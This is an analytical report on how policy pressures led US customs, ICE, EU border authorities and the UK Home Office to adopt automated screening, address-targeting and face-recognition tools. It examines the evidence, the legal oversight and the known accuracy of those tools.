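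UPS's case is weaker evidence of what the AI achieved. PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026) notes that UPS also upgraded its shipping systems to collect the extra data that CBP requires. Better data would reduce manual work even without AI. The newly dutiable parcels may also have been simpler than the earlier ones. The figures don't include an error rate, and a package can clear customs under the wrong code.

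Trade press reports suggest that other firms had to follow. In *AI is watching*, a 2025 Journal of Commerce article, Johnson wrote that CBP's use of AI was "forcing shippers and customs brokers to adopt technology". Johnson quotes a consultant and an executive at a customs technology company, both of whom could gain from demand for such technology. Surveys of importers are more mixed. The largest figure comes from *Adopting AI for trade* (2025), a survey that the International Chamber of Commerce ran with the World Trade Organization.

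| Source | What firms reported | Share | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Institute | Exploring AI or blockchain to manage trade | 40%, up from 6% a year earlier | Part of a company that sells trade software |
| Thomson Reuters Institute | Using software to manage tariff changes | 7% | As above |
| Thomson Reuters Institute | Using software to manage classification changes | 4% or 5% (the report gives both) | As above |
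| PwC | Using AI to prepare for customs audits | 9% | Sells customs advice |
| ICC | Using AI for any trade-related activity | Nearly 50% | Business association |

The ICC question is much broader than the others, and a firm that only uses AI to translate emails to a supplier could probably answer yes. The Thomson Reuters figure of 40% combines AI with blockchain, an unrelated technology for keeping shared records, and includes firms that were only exploring them. When surveys ask about actual customs work, the figures are below 10%. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI-powered trade software, accepts that use of such software "remains low". This is awkward for a seller, although the gap between interest and use is also a sales opportunity.

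Many firms hired people. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 43% reported a bigger budget for staff and 38% a bigger budget for technology. More respondents expected technology budgets to grow over the following year (65%) than staff budgets (52%), so technology use has probably risen since. The surveys are small or drawn from people who attend trade events, and none separates US importers facing the new tariffs from firms elsewhere that did not face them. They support only the narrow conclusion that the end of the exemption led at least one very large broker to automate most of its clearances, while the average importer was still mostly working by hand in early 2026.

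### An old licensing law applied to AI

US law forbids anyone without a broker's licence to conduct "customs business" for someone else. In January 2026 CBP applied this rule to AI in ruling HQ H350722, which concerned an unnamed foreign company with an online platform for importers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) and Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, describe how CBP judged each of the company's services.

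| Service | CBP's decision |
|---|---|
| Introducing importers to licensed brokers | Allowed, if the company stays out of decisions about the entry and out of the power of attorney |
| Reading shipping documents and filling in entry data | Needs a licence |
| Suggesting tariff codes with AI | Allowed up to six digits; needs a licence at eight or ten if the customer's broker files through the platform |
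| Submitting the form that registers a new importer | Needs a licence |

Even before the ruling, CBP let unlicensed firms supply codes of up to six digits for the security filings that importers make before a ship sails. Six digits are not enough to complete a customs entry, so CBP treats them as general information. Eight or ten digits are close to the finished filing. CBP rejected the document-reading tool because picking out the data for an entry is also part of preparing one. CBP said it made no difference whether a person or a program did this, according to Diaz Trade Law's *Even AI Needs A License* (2026).

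The ruling protects accountability, because CBP can discipline a licensed broker or revoke the licence but has little power over a foreign website. The rule also helps keep clients' information confidential, and CBP objected that messages between brokers and importers passed through the platform's own chat system. Sourcemap's *CBP Limits the Use of AI by Companies Submitting Customs Data* (2026) notes that customs business must also take place on US territory. Brokers benefit too, since the rule keeps unlicensed competitors out of the most valuable part of their work.

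The ruling does much less for accuracy. In the test by Yuvraj and Devarakonda, GPT-5-Thinking chose a wrong ten-digit code for 75% of products, and for 44.5% of products the first six digits were already wrong. About six in ten of its errors therefore arose in the part of the code that an unlicensed tool may suggest. Classifying Faraday Future's platforms as industrial robots would be one such error. If the six digits are wrong and a broker adds the last four without checking them, the broker will file the wrong code.

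Lawyers differ on how far the ban extends beyond platforms like this one. Finn thinks a tool might lawfully go past six digits if it gives only general guidance, has no connection to brokers and carries a meaningful disclaimer. Diaz Trade Law reads the ruling as generally requiring a licence for any classification past six digits that may end up in an entry. The licensing law covers work done for someone else, so an importer can classify its own goods. It is unclear when a company that sells the importer a ten-digit tool starts to act on the importer's behalf.

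In May 2026 the customs brokers' association asked CBP to confirm that brokers may use other companies' automation if they supervise it, according to International Trade Today's *NCBFAA Says AI a 'Natural Evolution,' Brokers Should Maintain Central Role* (2026). The association argued that the test should be who directs the work, regardless of the tool.

CBP's ruling was about who needs a licence, so Thomson Reuters goes too far in telling customers that it makes human review a legal requirement. A licensed broker must exercise "responsible supervision and control", but the ruling doesn't settle whether that means looking at every entry or only a sample. UPS, which has a licence, was already clearing nine packages in ten without manual work four months before CBP issued the ruling.

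## US deportation targets and software for finding people

President Trump's deportation policy, like his tariffs, gave a federal agency more work than its staff could manage with their existing tools. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the United States, so it needs to know where they live. Within five months of the president's first order, ICE officers were using ELITE, a tool from the data analysis company Palantir that maps people's likely addresses, and Mobile Fortify, an app that recognises faces. The order never mentions AI, but ICE cited it when paying Palantir for a closely related system. The link between policy and software is therefore better documented here than in the customs case.

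### What the orders and funding laws require

Executive Order 14159, *Protecting the American People Against Invasion* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on 20 January 2025, calls for "total and efficient enforcement" of immigration law against everyone the government can remove. Officials must also make unregistered immigrants register, encourage people to leave voluntarily and stop benefits for those not entitled to them. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the ICE branch that investigates crimes such as trafficking, must make immigration its primary mission. This work requires a great deal of data, but the order's only explicit measure for handling the workload is to hire many more officers, as far as funds allow. A clause on information sharing deals mainly with state and local governments and doesn't call for a joint database.

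A second White House order, on border security, says there is "limited information on the precise whereabouts" of many recent migrants. Its policy section mentions technology only as support for walls and other barriers.

Neither order sets a number of arrests. The administration later demanded 3,000 a day, a pace that ICE had not reached in July 2025, according to Axios' *How the GOP spending bill will fund immigration enforcement* (2025). At that pace, about 6,000 agents would make about 1.1 million arrests a year. If an officer needs three hours to trace one person's address by hand, tracing 3,000 people a day would take 9,000 hours, the full working day of 1,125 officers. An official quoted in Latin Post's *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* (2026) said that Palantir's system reduced hours of investigative work to 10 or 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per person, the same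 job would take 94 officers.

The funding laws do pay for AI, but mostly at the border. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) almost $200 billion over five years, according to a summary by a member of Congress (Underwood 2025, *DHS-Related Provisions in Public Law 119-21*). The Rockefeller Institute (2025) lists biometric and AI-driven surveillance among its purposes, and Reason's *The 'Big Beautiful Bill' Funds an Expensive Immigration Crackdown* reports over $6 billion for autonomous screening at the border. The Secure America Act (*Public Law 119–98*), passed in June 2026, names AI and machine learning in a clause on inspection equipment for finding drugs. Its clause on maintaining the computer systems for ICE's deportation operations refers only to "information technology".

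### ImmigrationOS

On 11 April 2025 ICE awarded Palantir $30 million to build a prototype called the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. The procurement notice, ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), states that the agency's deportation branch "urgently requires" the system in support of presidential orders, including Executive Order 14159. It lists three functions:

- choosing whom to arrest and planning the arrests, with priority for gang members, violent criminals and people who have overstayed visas
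- tracking people who leave the country voluntarily, in near real time
- managing each case from identification to removal, including the logistics of deportation

The second function closely follows the clause on voluntary departure in Executive Order 14159. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* reports that ICE also argued it could not properly carry out the president's orders without these capabilities. In September 2025, ICE renewed the contract for another $29.9 million and cited the executive order again.

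These notices are strong evidence that the policy led to the purchase. But ICE had a motive to stress the urgency of the orders, because urgency let it skip competitive bidding. In the legal analysis *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) add that if ICE needs Palantir only because it already depends on Palantir, the same argument could justify no-bid contracts indefinitely.

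There is no good evidence that the White House had this system in mind when it wrote the order, so the system's adoption looks unintended, unlike the Detective Border's.

### How ELITE works

ICE put ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) into operation on 7 June 2025. It overlaps with the targeting function of ImmigrationOS, but Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether ICE bought it under the same contract. 404 Media revealed the tool in *ELITE* in January 2026 and published a version of its leaked manual two weeks later in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. These reports, court testimony and DHS's public entry describe roughly the following process.

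1. ELITE combines records from several agencies. They include ICE's main enforcement database, court and criminal records, and addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services. Direct Message News' *ICE gave 12,000 new hires access to a surveillance tool* (2026) counts 12 government sources, while Latin Post reports 30 to 40 datasets for the Palantir system. ICE also planned to buy data from LexisNexis to feed into a Palantir platform, according to 404 Media's *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*.
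2. Commercial large language models find addresses in documents such as rap sheets and warrants, where the text is often hard to read. The software then puts the addresses into a standard form, so that "12 Elm St #4B" and "12 Elm Street, Apartment 4B" count as one place.
3. The software gives each person's current address a confidence score. The scale runs from 0 to 100, according to Particle's *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, a news summary.
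4. An officer sees possible targets as pins on a map and can open a dossier on each one, with a name, photograph, date of birth and immigration number. Filters narrow the map by categories such as criminality and location.
5. The officer can draw a shape around an area to select the people inside it. The tool can also display a heat map and export a list of targets, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in US immigration policy.

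The confidence score is about where a person lives, not whether they are deportable or dangerous. If the scores are well calibrated, officers who visit 100 addresses with a score of 80 should find about 80 of the people they want. Outsiders can't check this because ELITE's accuracy is one of many things that Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found missing from the public record.

Officers may still go to an area where each pin has a low score if many pins are close together. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes sworn testimony from an ICE official in an Oregon case, who said officers would choose a denser area over a house with one pin and perhaps a 10% chance that the person lived there. Suppose an apartment block has ten pins, each with a 10% chance of being right. If the chances are independent, officers have a 65% chance of finding at least one target there, compared with 10%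 at the house. On average, only one of the ten targets will live in the block. If it has 100 residents, the other 99 are people ICE wasn't looking for, and officers may question them too.

### Address software or targeting software

DHS describes ELITE as a much more limited tool. Its *AI Use Case Inventory* lists ELITE as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Under the White House budget office's rules, AI for law enforcement is presumed high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular use does not meet the definition. DHS justifies its decision by saying that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, that officers review the results, and that arrests follow from a full investigation.

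The same entry describes the outputs as "enriched leads", from which officers choose those worth acting on. The leaked manual covers dossiers, filters and target lists as well as addresses. Skinner, a critic of ICE, quotes a warning that the tool is "not for mass prioritization of locations", but the Oregon testimony describes officers using it to choose locations. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the manual also says normal safeguards may have to be turned off for "special operations" against groups selected in advance. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, concludes that the inventory appears to significantly understate what the tool does.

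Both descriptions could be accurate if they cover different parts of the system. DHS may be describing only the language models, which extract addresses. The map and the score could run on rules that people wrote, which the federal definition of AI excludes. In that case, the inventory leaves out the part of ELITE that most affects where officers go.

Whether DHS's classification is right depends on what "a principal basis" means. Just Security, a law and policy journal, discussed the same phrase in the Biden-era rules and argued that it covers any important factor, even if other factors matter more. DHS's narrower view is reasonable when officers already have a warrant for a particular person and use ELITE to find the address. It is much less convincing when officers choose which neighbourhood to enter based on the density of pins, since that choice affects who gets stopped.

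This classification exempts ELITE from the rules for high-impact uses, which require an agency to test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff, build in a fail-safe and give people a way to appeal. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone could challenge DHS's decision. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that 46 active DHS uses, including ELITE, have this status, compared with 51 that DHS accepts are high-impact.

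### The missing privacy assessment

The E-Government Act of 2002 applies to ELITE whether or not it counts as high-impact AI. The act requires agencies to conduct and publish a privacy impact assessment for new technology that collects or shares personal information. The assessment explains what data an agency collects, how long it keeps the data, who can search it and what people can do about mistakes. Loftus (2026) reported in The Intercept article *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that DHS had not published an assessment for ELITE by September 2026.

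DHS may have written an assessment for ELITE without releasing it. In the spring of 2025, Palantir told its staff that it was working with ICE to review and update such documents. But DHS did publish one for *Repository for Analytics (RAVEn)*, an analysis tool that ICE built before returning to Palantir. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer, told The Intercept that the department's privacy office had published one assessment in the past year. It published 228 during her three and a half years there, or about 65 a year. This suggests that ELITE's missing assessment is part of a general decline.

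The lack of an assessment matters more because so many people have access to ELITE. ICE added over 12,000 employees in a hiring drive, and thousands started work before their background checks were complete. Officers told Loftus that ELITE is standard on deportation officers' phones and that new recruits can use it without full clearance. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus.

Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues also raise a legal question about data matching. Federal law requires agencies that run certain matching programmes to sign a formal agreement, notify the people concerned and let them verify the information before the agency acts against them. There is no public sign that ICE took these steps for ELITE, but too little is known to say whether the law covers it.

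ICE's handling of records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows what can go wrong when agencies pool data. In 2025 ICE signed an agreement that would give it the personal data of nearly 80 million patients, according to Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026). In December a federal judge let health officials share some details about immigrants without lawful status from the states that had sued. In January 2026 they sent ICE data on millions of people, including legal residents, and a separate file on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens.

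ICE passed the larger dataset to Palantir, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. The judge paused the sharing in late May, but health officials then sent the dataset to ICE again by mistake. ICE said it had deleted the new copy and had not used it for enforcement, and then found that half a dozen users had the January version. Palantir said it had purged the data. ICE could not say with certainty that it had found every copy, though none of this proves that the wrong records reached ELITE.

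### Mobile Fortify

ELITE helps officers find an address, and Mobile Fortify helps them identify a person they have already stopped. The app compares the person's face or fingerprints with agency records. ICE and CBP began using it in May 2025. The Japanese company NEC supplies the technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

Face searches have a base-rate problem because each one compares a photograph with a huge number of others. If a system wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, a search of 50 million records would produce about 50 false matches. A well-designed app ranks the possible matches and rejects weak ones, but the officer still needs another way to confirm who the person is.

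DHS accepts that Mobile Fortify is high-impact. But in January 2026, eight months after officers started using it, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or the plan for monitoring harm, and had not set up an adequate fail-safe or a way for people to contest a match. The budget office's rules gave agencies until April 2026 to complete such safeguards or stop using the system. DHS generally filled in the missing sections for high-impact uses in a revised inventory that July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). So for most of the first year, the two classifications made little difference in practice, because ICE used ELITE without having to provide the safeguards and used Mobile Fortify before completing them.

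### Accuracy and unlawful arrests

Palantir argues that its software should reduce mistakes in immigration enforcement. In an internal document, which 404 Media published in *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*, the company describes poor data as a significant risk and says better data would help agencies make accurate decisions. This is plausible, since officers with a current address are less likely to go to the wrong home. The company also acknowledges that "there will be failures in the removal operations process". ICE and Palantir have declined to say whether there are safeguards against mistaken identity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025).

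The closest public link between ELITE and wrongful detention comes from Oregon, where ICE arrested more than 30 farmworkers around Woodburn on 30 October 2025. Lawyers reached only five of them, and all five were released after their detentions were ruled unlawful (Bartholomew, 2025, *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful*). According to Particle's summary, an officer testifying about a Woodburn raid said agents had used ELITE to find "target-rich" areas.

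These five cases aren't enough to calculate ELITE's error rate, because nobody knows how many of the other detentions were unlawful. An arrest can also be unlawful even if the software gave the correct address. A map of likely addresses can't show whether the people officers meet there are deportable or whether officers may arrest them without a warrant.

Other cases have no known connection to the software. In November 2025 officers pulled over Juanita Avila, a permanent resident, in Cottage Grove, Oregon, detained her, and then released her. Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Cottage Grove woman's story of ICE actions part of judge's decision* (2026) doesn't mention ELITE. Her statement was part of a case in which a federal judge ordered ICE to stop making warrantless arrests in Oregon without first assessing whether each person was likely to escape. Courthouse News quotes the judge describing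 the arrests as an established practice.

DHS maintains that its enforcement is lawful and has called judges who ruled against it "activist judges". Its main defence of ELITE is the inventory entry, which relies on officers checking the results. The public record does not show how often officers reject an address after checking it.

### What the targets created and what they enlarged

Palantir began working with ICE long before 2025. News reports often give the start as 2014, but Palantir says 2010. ICE's older systems could already search government databases for people. From 2019 ICE also used a "Hurricane Score" to rate how likely people were to abscond, but it had retired the score by July 2026. In 2025, the users, purpose and amount of Palantir's software changed.

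| Capability | Before January 2025 | During 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Case management | HSI used a Palantir system | ICE built ImmigrationOS on top of it |
| Search and analysis | HSI used Palantir's FALCON until 2022, then developed RAVEn itself | ICE returned to Palantir |
| Palantir's work for deportation officers | Palantir refused it during Trump's first term | Palantir accepted it in April |
| Maps with address confidence scores | ICE did not yet have ELITE | ICE introduced ELITE in June |
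| Face recognition | CBP already matched faces at the border | ICE and CBP officers got Mobile Fortify in May |
| AI uses listed by ICE | 23 in the 2024 inventory | 51 in the 2025 inventory |

The last row needs some caution. The American Immigration Council, the source of the figure of 23, notes that wider reporting rules had already increased the number of uses that agencies disclosed. Generative AI was also spreading through government. CBP's list grew by about 40%, from 59 to 83, while ICE's more than doubled.

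In an internal document, Palantir attributes the urgency in 2025 to the failure of ICE's in-house software, RAVEn, and the new focus on immigration enforcement. FALCON had almost 3,700 active users when ICE shut it down, and RAVEn had only a small fraction of that after five years of development. Palantir had an interest in criticising a rival product, but the timing supports its account, since HSI leaders had returned to the company in late 2024, before Trump took office, to discuss bringing back commercial software for investigations.

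HSI would therefore probably have bought more commercial software even without the January order, perhaps from Palantir. The extension to deportation officers is much harder to explain without the order. Palantir had refused that work in 2020 because of the risk of human rights violations and disproportionate enforcement. In 2025 it justified its reversal by citing a shift in public opinion and ICE's new mission. The budget office's April 2025 instruction to speed up the use of AI cannot have started the project, since ICE had asked Palantir for help by March. The evidence linking Mobile Fortify to the deportation orders is weaker and rests mostly on timing.

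The press first reported the goal of 3,000 arrests a day in late May 2025, after ICE had signed the ImmigrationOS contract, so the goal didn't cause that purchase. It probably encouraged officers to use the tools more. Hiring didn't relieve the pressure, even though the order asked for more officers and Congress paid for them. One recruit told Loftus that ELITE was among the first applications new officers received "so they can start working". Software that suggests where to go may be more useful to staff with shortened training than to experienced officers with their own leads.

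The arrest goal may also have made careful targeting less attractive. A federal judge in Washington, DC, noted that White House adviser Stephen Miller had told ICE to stop developing target lists and simply go out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Halts ICE's Use of Warrantless DC Immigration Arrests*. If ICE followed that instruction, it would have less use for ELITE's individual dossiers, but a map of the densest areas would still help it decide where to send officers.

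## Travel and visa screening at European borders

European governments also use software to decide whom to examine, and EU law describes some of it openly. The regulation behind ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation, requires officials to run an algorithm on every application. The regulation never mentions AI, but it does name the software, so this is not strictly indirect adoption. ETIAS is a useful comparison because it shows how much oversight legislators can write into a law when they know they are approving an automated system. Indirect adoption is clearer in Britain, where the Home Office graded visa applicants partly by nationality for five years with a tool that no statute mentioned.

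### The two systems in late 2026

The Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the EU. It stores each visitor's fingerprints and facial image with the date and place of every entry and exit, and calculates how long the visitor may stay, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024). It began in October 2025 and has been fully operational since 10 April 2026, according to Caribbean News Digital's *La Unión Europea mantiene la incertidumbre sobre la fecha de lanzamiento*.

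Recording every visitor gives border guards more work than they can easily handle. If taking fingerprints and a photograph adds 90 seconds per person, a plane with 200 first-time visitors adds five hours of officers' time. That makes automated gates more attractive. An e-gate checks that the passport is genuine, compares the traveller's face or fingerprints with the data on the passport's chip and confirms the right to enter. An officer takes over if the match fails. In October 2026 airlines and airports asked for simpler biometric checks and more registration before travel (Liang, 2026, *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*).

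Authorities reported having to switch off the EU's Entry-Exit System (EES) when too many people arrived, so they collected no biometrics from those passengers (Macdonald, 2026, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*). A formal grace period ended on 6 September (Corry, 2026, *Nine EU member states quietly given extra time to implement the Entry-Exit System*), but officials informally let nine countries delay the full checks indefinitely (Liang, 2026, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*).

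Under the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), people who don't need a visa, such as British and American tourists, will apply online and pay €20 before visiting any of 30 countries. The EU adopted the law in 2018, and in March 2025 ministers were still planning a launch in the last quarter of 2026 (EU Tourism Platform, *European Commission announces revised timeline for EES and ETIAS*, 2025). In August 2026 the EU postponed the launch indefinitely (Euronews, *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*, 2026). The Commission told the consumer group Which? that it had not set a new date (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). Corry attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, or EES (*ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, 2026).

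Gaps in the EES also matter because ETIAS will rely on its records. Suppose one border post records a visitor's arrival, but the post she leaves through has suspended recording. Unless someone corrects her file, she will look like an overstayer when ETIAS checks for past overstays. If people of one nationality often leave through that post, that nationality will also seem to overstay more than others.

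### What happens to an application

*Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out the procedure. The form asks for identity and passport details, home address, education, occupation and the country of first stay. It also asks about criminal convictions, recent stays in conflict zones and past orders to leave a country. The system records the applicant's IP address but collects no fingerprints or photograph.

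Software then compares the answers with several sources. A match is called a hit, and the consequences depend on its source.

| What the software finds | What a national officer must do |
|---|---|
| The Schengen Information System, a shared police and border database, lists the passport as lost or stolen, or contains an order to refuse the person entry | Refuse |
| Other records match, such as a past overstay, a refused visa, or Europol or Interpol data | Assess the risk and decide |
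| The applicant answered yes to a question about convictions, conflict zones or orders to leave | Assess the risk and decide |
| The applicant matches a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or serious crime | Assess the security risk and decide |
| The applicant fits the screening rules | Assess the person individually, never decide automatically |

If the system finds no hit, it issues the authorisation automatically. Officials review only the applicants it flags, so they will not notice anyone it wrongly lets through.

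A hit goes first to the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, which has 12 hours to check it. If the hit is false and there are no others, the unit deletes it and the system issues the authorisation. This check should work well for mistaken identity, such as when an applicant shares a name and date of birth with a wanted person, but it can do little about a bad screening rule. If a rule flags men aged 18 to 30 from a particular city, the unit will confirm a hit on a 25-year-old man from that city because he fits the rule, even if the rule is useless for predicting risk.

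The file then goes to a national office, usually in the country that supplied the matching data. When the hit comes from the screening rules, no country supplied the data, so the file goes to the country where the applicant plans to stay first. Two people who fit the same rule could therefore face different officers and standards if one is flying to Lisbon and the other to Warsaw.

The applicant should get a decision within 96 hours of applying, unless the office asks for more documents or an interview. If the office consults another member state and that state objects, the office must generally refuse the application, but an objection from Europol is not binding. An officer who has doubts but not enough reason to refuse can approve the trip and add a flag recommending a closer check at the border, which can delay the traveller on arrival.

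To refuse someone on grounds of risk, an officer needs facts about that person, or reasonable grounds based on such facts, so fitting a statistical profile should not be enough. The officer must record a justification whether they issue or refuse, so agreeing with the software is not the easier choice. Applicants can appeal a refusal only in the country that issued it, under that country's law.

### How officials set the risk indicators

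The regulation's chapter on *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist* describes the rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". They compare each application with a set of risk indicators, and officials produce these in three steps, which Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, also sets out:

1. The European Commission defines risks of three kinds: security, illegal immigration and epidemic disease. It can use statistics on overstays and refusals, correlations between answers on the form and later overstaying, and evidence from member states or health bodies.
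2. The Commission specifies those risks in a further legal act and reviews them at least every six months.
3. The Central Unit turns each specific risk into indicators, which combine data on age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and occupation.

A hypothetical indicator might be "nationality X, living in city Y, aged 20 to 35, no higher education". The matching is rule-based. But the law allows officials to use correlations without limiting how they find them, so an analyst could use machine learning to search past data for promising combinations and write the best ones as rules. Someone inspecting the list would not see how the rules were found.

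Indicators must be targeted and proportionate, and can't be based solely on sex or age. They can't use information revealing race, ethnic origin, religion or several other characteristics. Nationality isn't among these, and the text doesn't expressly rule out an indicator that uses nationality alone. Permitted data can also serve as a proxy for prohibited data. If most residents of a city belong to one ethnic group, combining nationality with city of residence may identify members of that group almost as well as asking about ethnicity.

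Screening can also raise the refusal rates that are then used to justify it. Suppose two nationalities each submit 10,000 applications and pose the same risk. Database hits lead to 20 refusals in each group. An indicator also sends 2,000 applicants from the first group to officers, who refuse 5% of them, or 100 people. The first group's refusal rate is now 1.2% and the second's is 0.2%. The regulation lists abnormal refusal rates as grounds for defining a risk, so officials could treat the gap as confirmation of the indicator.

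Overstay data from the EES are a partial remedy because they cover people the system approved, but nobody can observe whether the 100 refused applicants would have overstayed. Frontex could learn more by letting the system approve a small random sample of applicants who match an indicator but raise no other concern, then recording how many overstay. This would be hard to justify for security risks but reasonable for many immigration risks.

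The EU is extending algorithmic risk screening to people who need visas. Yang and colleagues report that a 2021 regulation lets authorities use algorithm-based risk indicators in the Visa Information System, the shared database of short-stay visa applications.

### Who checks the rules

The Central Unit has to assess indicators before using them, evaluate them afterwards and audit their effect on fundamental rights. It must also consult a Screening Board made up of national offices, Frontex and Europol. An independent Fundamental Rights Guidance Board advises the Screening Board. Two of its five members come from Frontex's own rights office and consultative forum, and the other three come from two data protection bodies and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), according to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*.

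The rights board began work unusually early, in 2023, and was involved in developing the screening rules that year, according to eucrim's *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*. In June 2025 it discussed how to assess indicators in advance, according to FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*. *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025) reports that the board later issued guidance on giving refused applicants reasons, access to their files and transparency about profiling. ICE officers, by contrast, used ELITE for more than a year without a published privacy assessment.

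The advisory board's weakness is that its recommendations are not binding. The Screening Board must consider them but can reject them, and the Central Unit makes the final choice of indicators. Statewatch's *Travel intelligence* also criticised a proposal to exempt the EU's large databases from the AI Act, and the final Act gives those databases extra time to comply. The screening rules may fall outside the Act anyway because they are rule-based software.

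### The ruling on air passenger data

The EU already profiles air passengers under a 2016 directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. Airlines send these records to a police-linked unit in each country before departure. The unit checks passengers, including EU citizens, against databases and "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive mentions automated processing but not AI.

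In 2017, the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the EU. On 21 June 2022, in case C-817/19, the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the screening criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review.

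The Court also relied on the directive's requirements that an official review each match individually and that passengers be able to seek a remedy in court. If nobody can tell why a program flagged someone, the official and the passenger have nothing definite to review or contest. The Court added that the criteria must take account of evidence both for and against a passenger, and must not discriminate, even indirectly.

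Lawyers can still disagree about how much machine learning this allows. A model that updates its own weights every night is clearly unlawful. A model that analysts train once a year, inspect and freeze may pass the first part of the reasoning because it has human review and fixed criteria, but if it has thousands of inputs, it could still be too opaque. A short list of rules that analysts found with machine learning would probably be lawful if they could explain and defend each rule.

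The ruling interprets a different law from the ETIAS regulation, but the same rights to privacy and a judicial remedy apply to both. A self-learning version of ETIAS would be difficult to defend after 2022, especially since the regulation makes the Central Unit responsible for setting and revising the indicators.

The case shows that a court can stop a use of AI that legislators never considered. The Court could rely on a specific word in the directive. If the directive had simply told police to "identify high-risk passengers", the Court would have had to rely on general rights alone. The judgment came four years after countries had to start applying the directive, in May 2018. The Court also did not investigate what software the national units were running, so someone else would have had to discover any unit that was unlawfully using a self-learning model.

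### The UK visa streaming tool

From 2015 the British Home Office used a streaming tool to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. Nationality was one of the inputs, and the department kept a confidential list of nationalities it considered higher risk. Officers scrutinised red applications more closely and took longer over them. The Home Office maintained that the tool only allocated work and that an officer decided every case.

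No law required or described the tool the Home Office used to sort visa applications. The Equality Act 2010 lets ministers authorise officials to treat people differently by nationality in immigration matters, but it does not mention software. The Home Office was moving visa decisions from many overseas posts to a few large centres and aimed to decide most visit applications within 15 working days. A tool that sent simple applications to a faster process suited both aims. This fits the pattern of indirect adoption, but the evidence for the link is circumstantial, and the department might have wanted such a tool even without the consolidation.

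Britain's borders and immigration inspector warned in 2017 that the tool could in effect make the decisions. An officer who opens a file marked red expects to find problems, and may treat an ordinary gap in the paperwork as one. Past refusals also influenced which nationalities counted as risky, so the tool had the same circular problem as the ETIAS example above.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal group Foxglove challenged the tool in court, arguing that it discriminated by race. In August 2020, before any hearing on the merits, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, without accepting that the tool was unlawful. The challenge therefore ended the practice faster than the passenger data case did, but it set no legal precedent for later tools.

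As an interim measure, officials sorted applications using details about the individual, such as previous travel, but not nationality. The department later introduced the Complexity Application Routing Solution, a tool that routes applications by how complex they appear. It is unclear how much nationality affects that routing. A rule about travel history could reintroduce some of its influence, because people from poorer countries have had fewer chances to travel.

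Automated sorting continued elsewhere in the immigration system, where a machine learning tool picks out couples to investigate for possible sham marriages. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained Home Office figures showing that the tool flagged some nationalities, including Greeks and Bulgarians, more often than others. Mark and Morison list the department's spousal visa AI among the widely cited failures of automated decisions in government.

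Another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends enforcement action against people without a right to stay. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officers must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but need not explain why they accept one. This favours acceptance and is a much weaker check than the ETIAS requirement to justify either decision.

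### Evidence on accuracy

The best figures are still those on air passengers, where human reviewers upheld at most about one match in six. These figures show how many people the software flagged needlessly, but not how many dangerous passengers it missed, because nobody reviews the passengers it cleared.

The British evidence is more limited. A difference in flagging rates between nationalities doesn't prove bias on its own, because the rate of sham marriages could differ too. To settle the question, investigators would need to examine a random sample of couples from every nationality, including those the tool passed. The visa streaming case ended before a court could examine how accurately red ratings predicted abuse.

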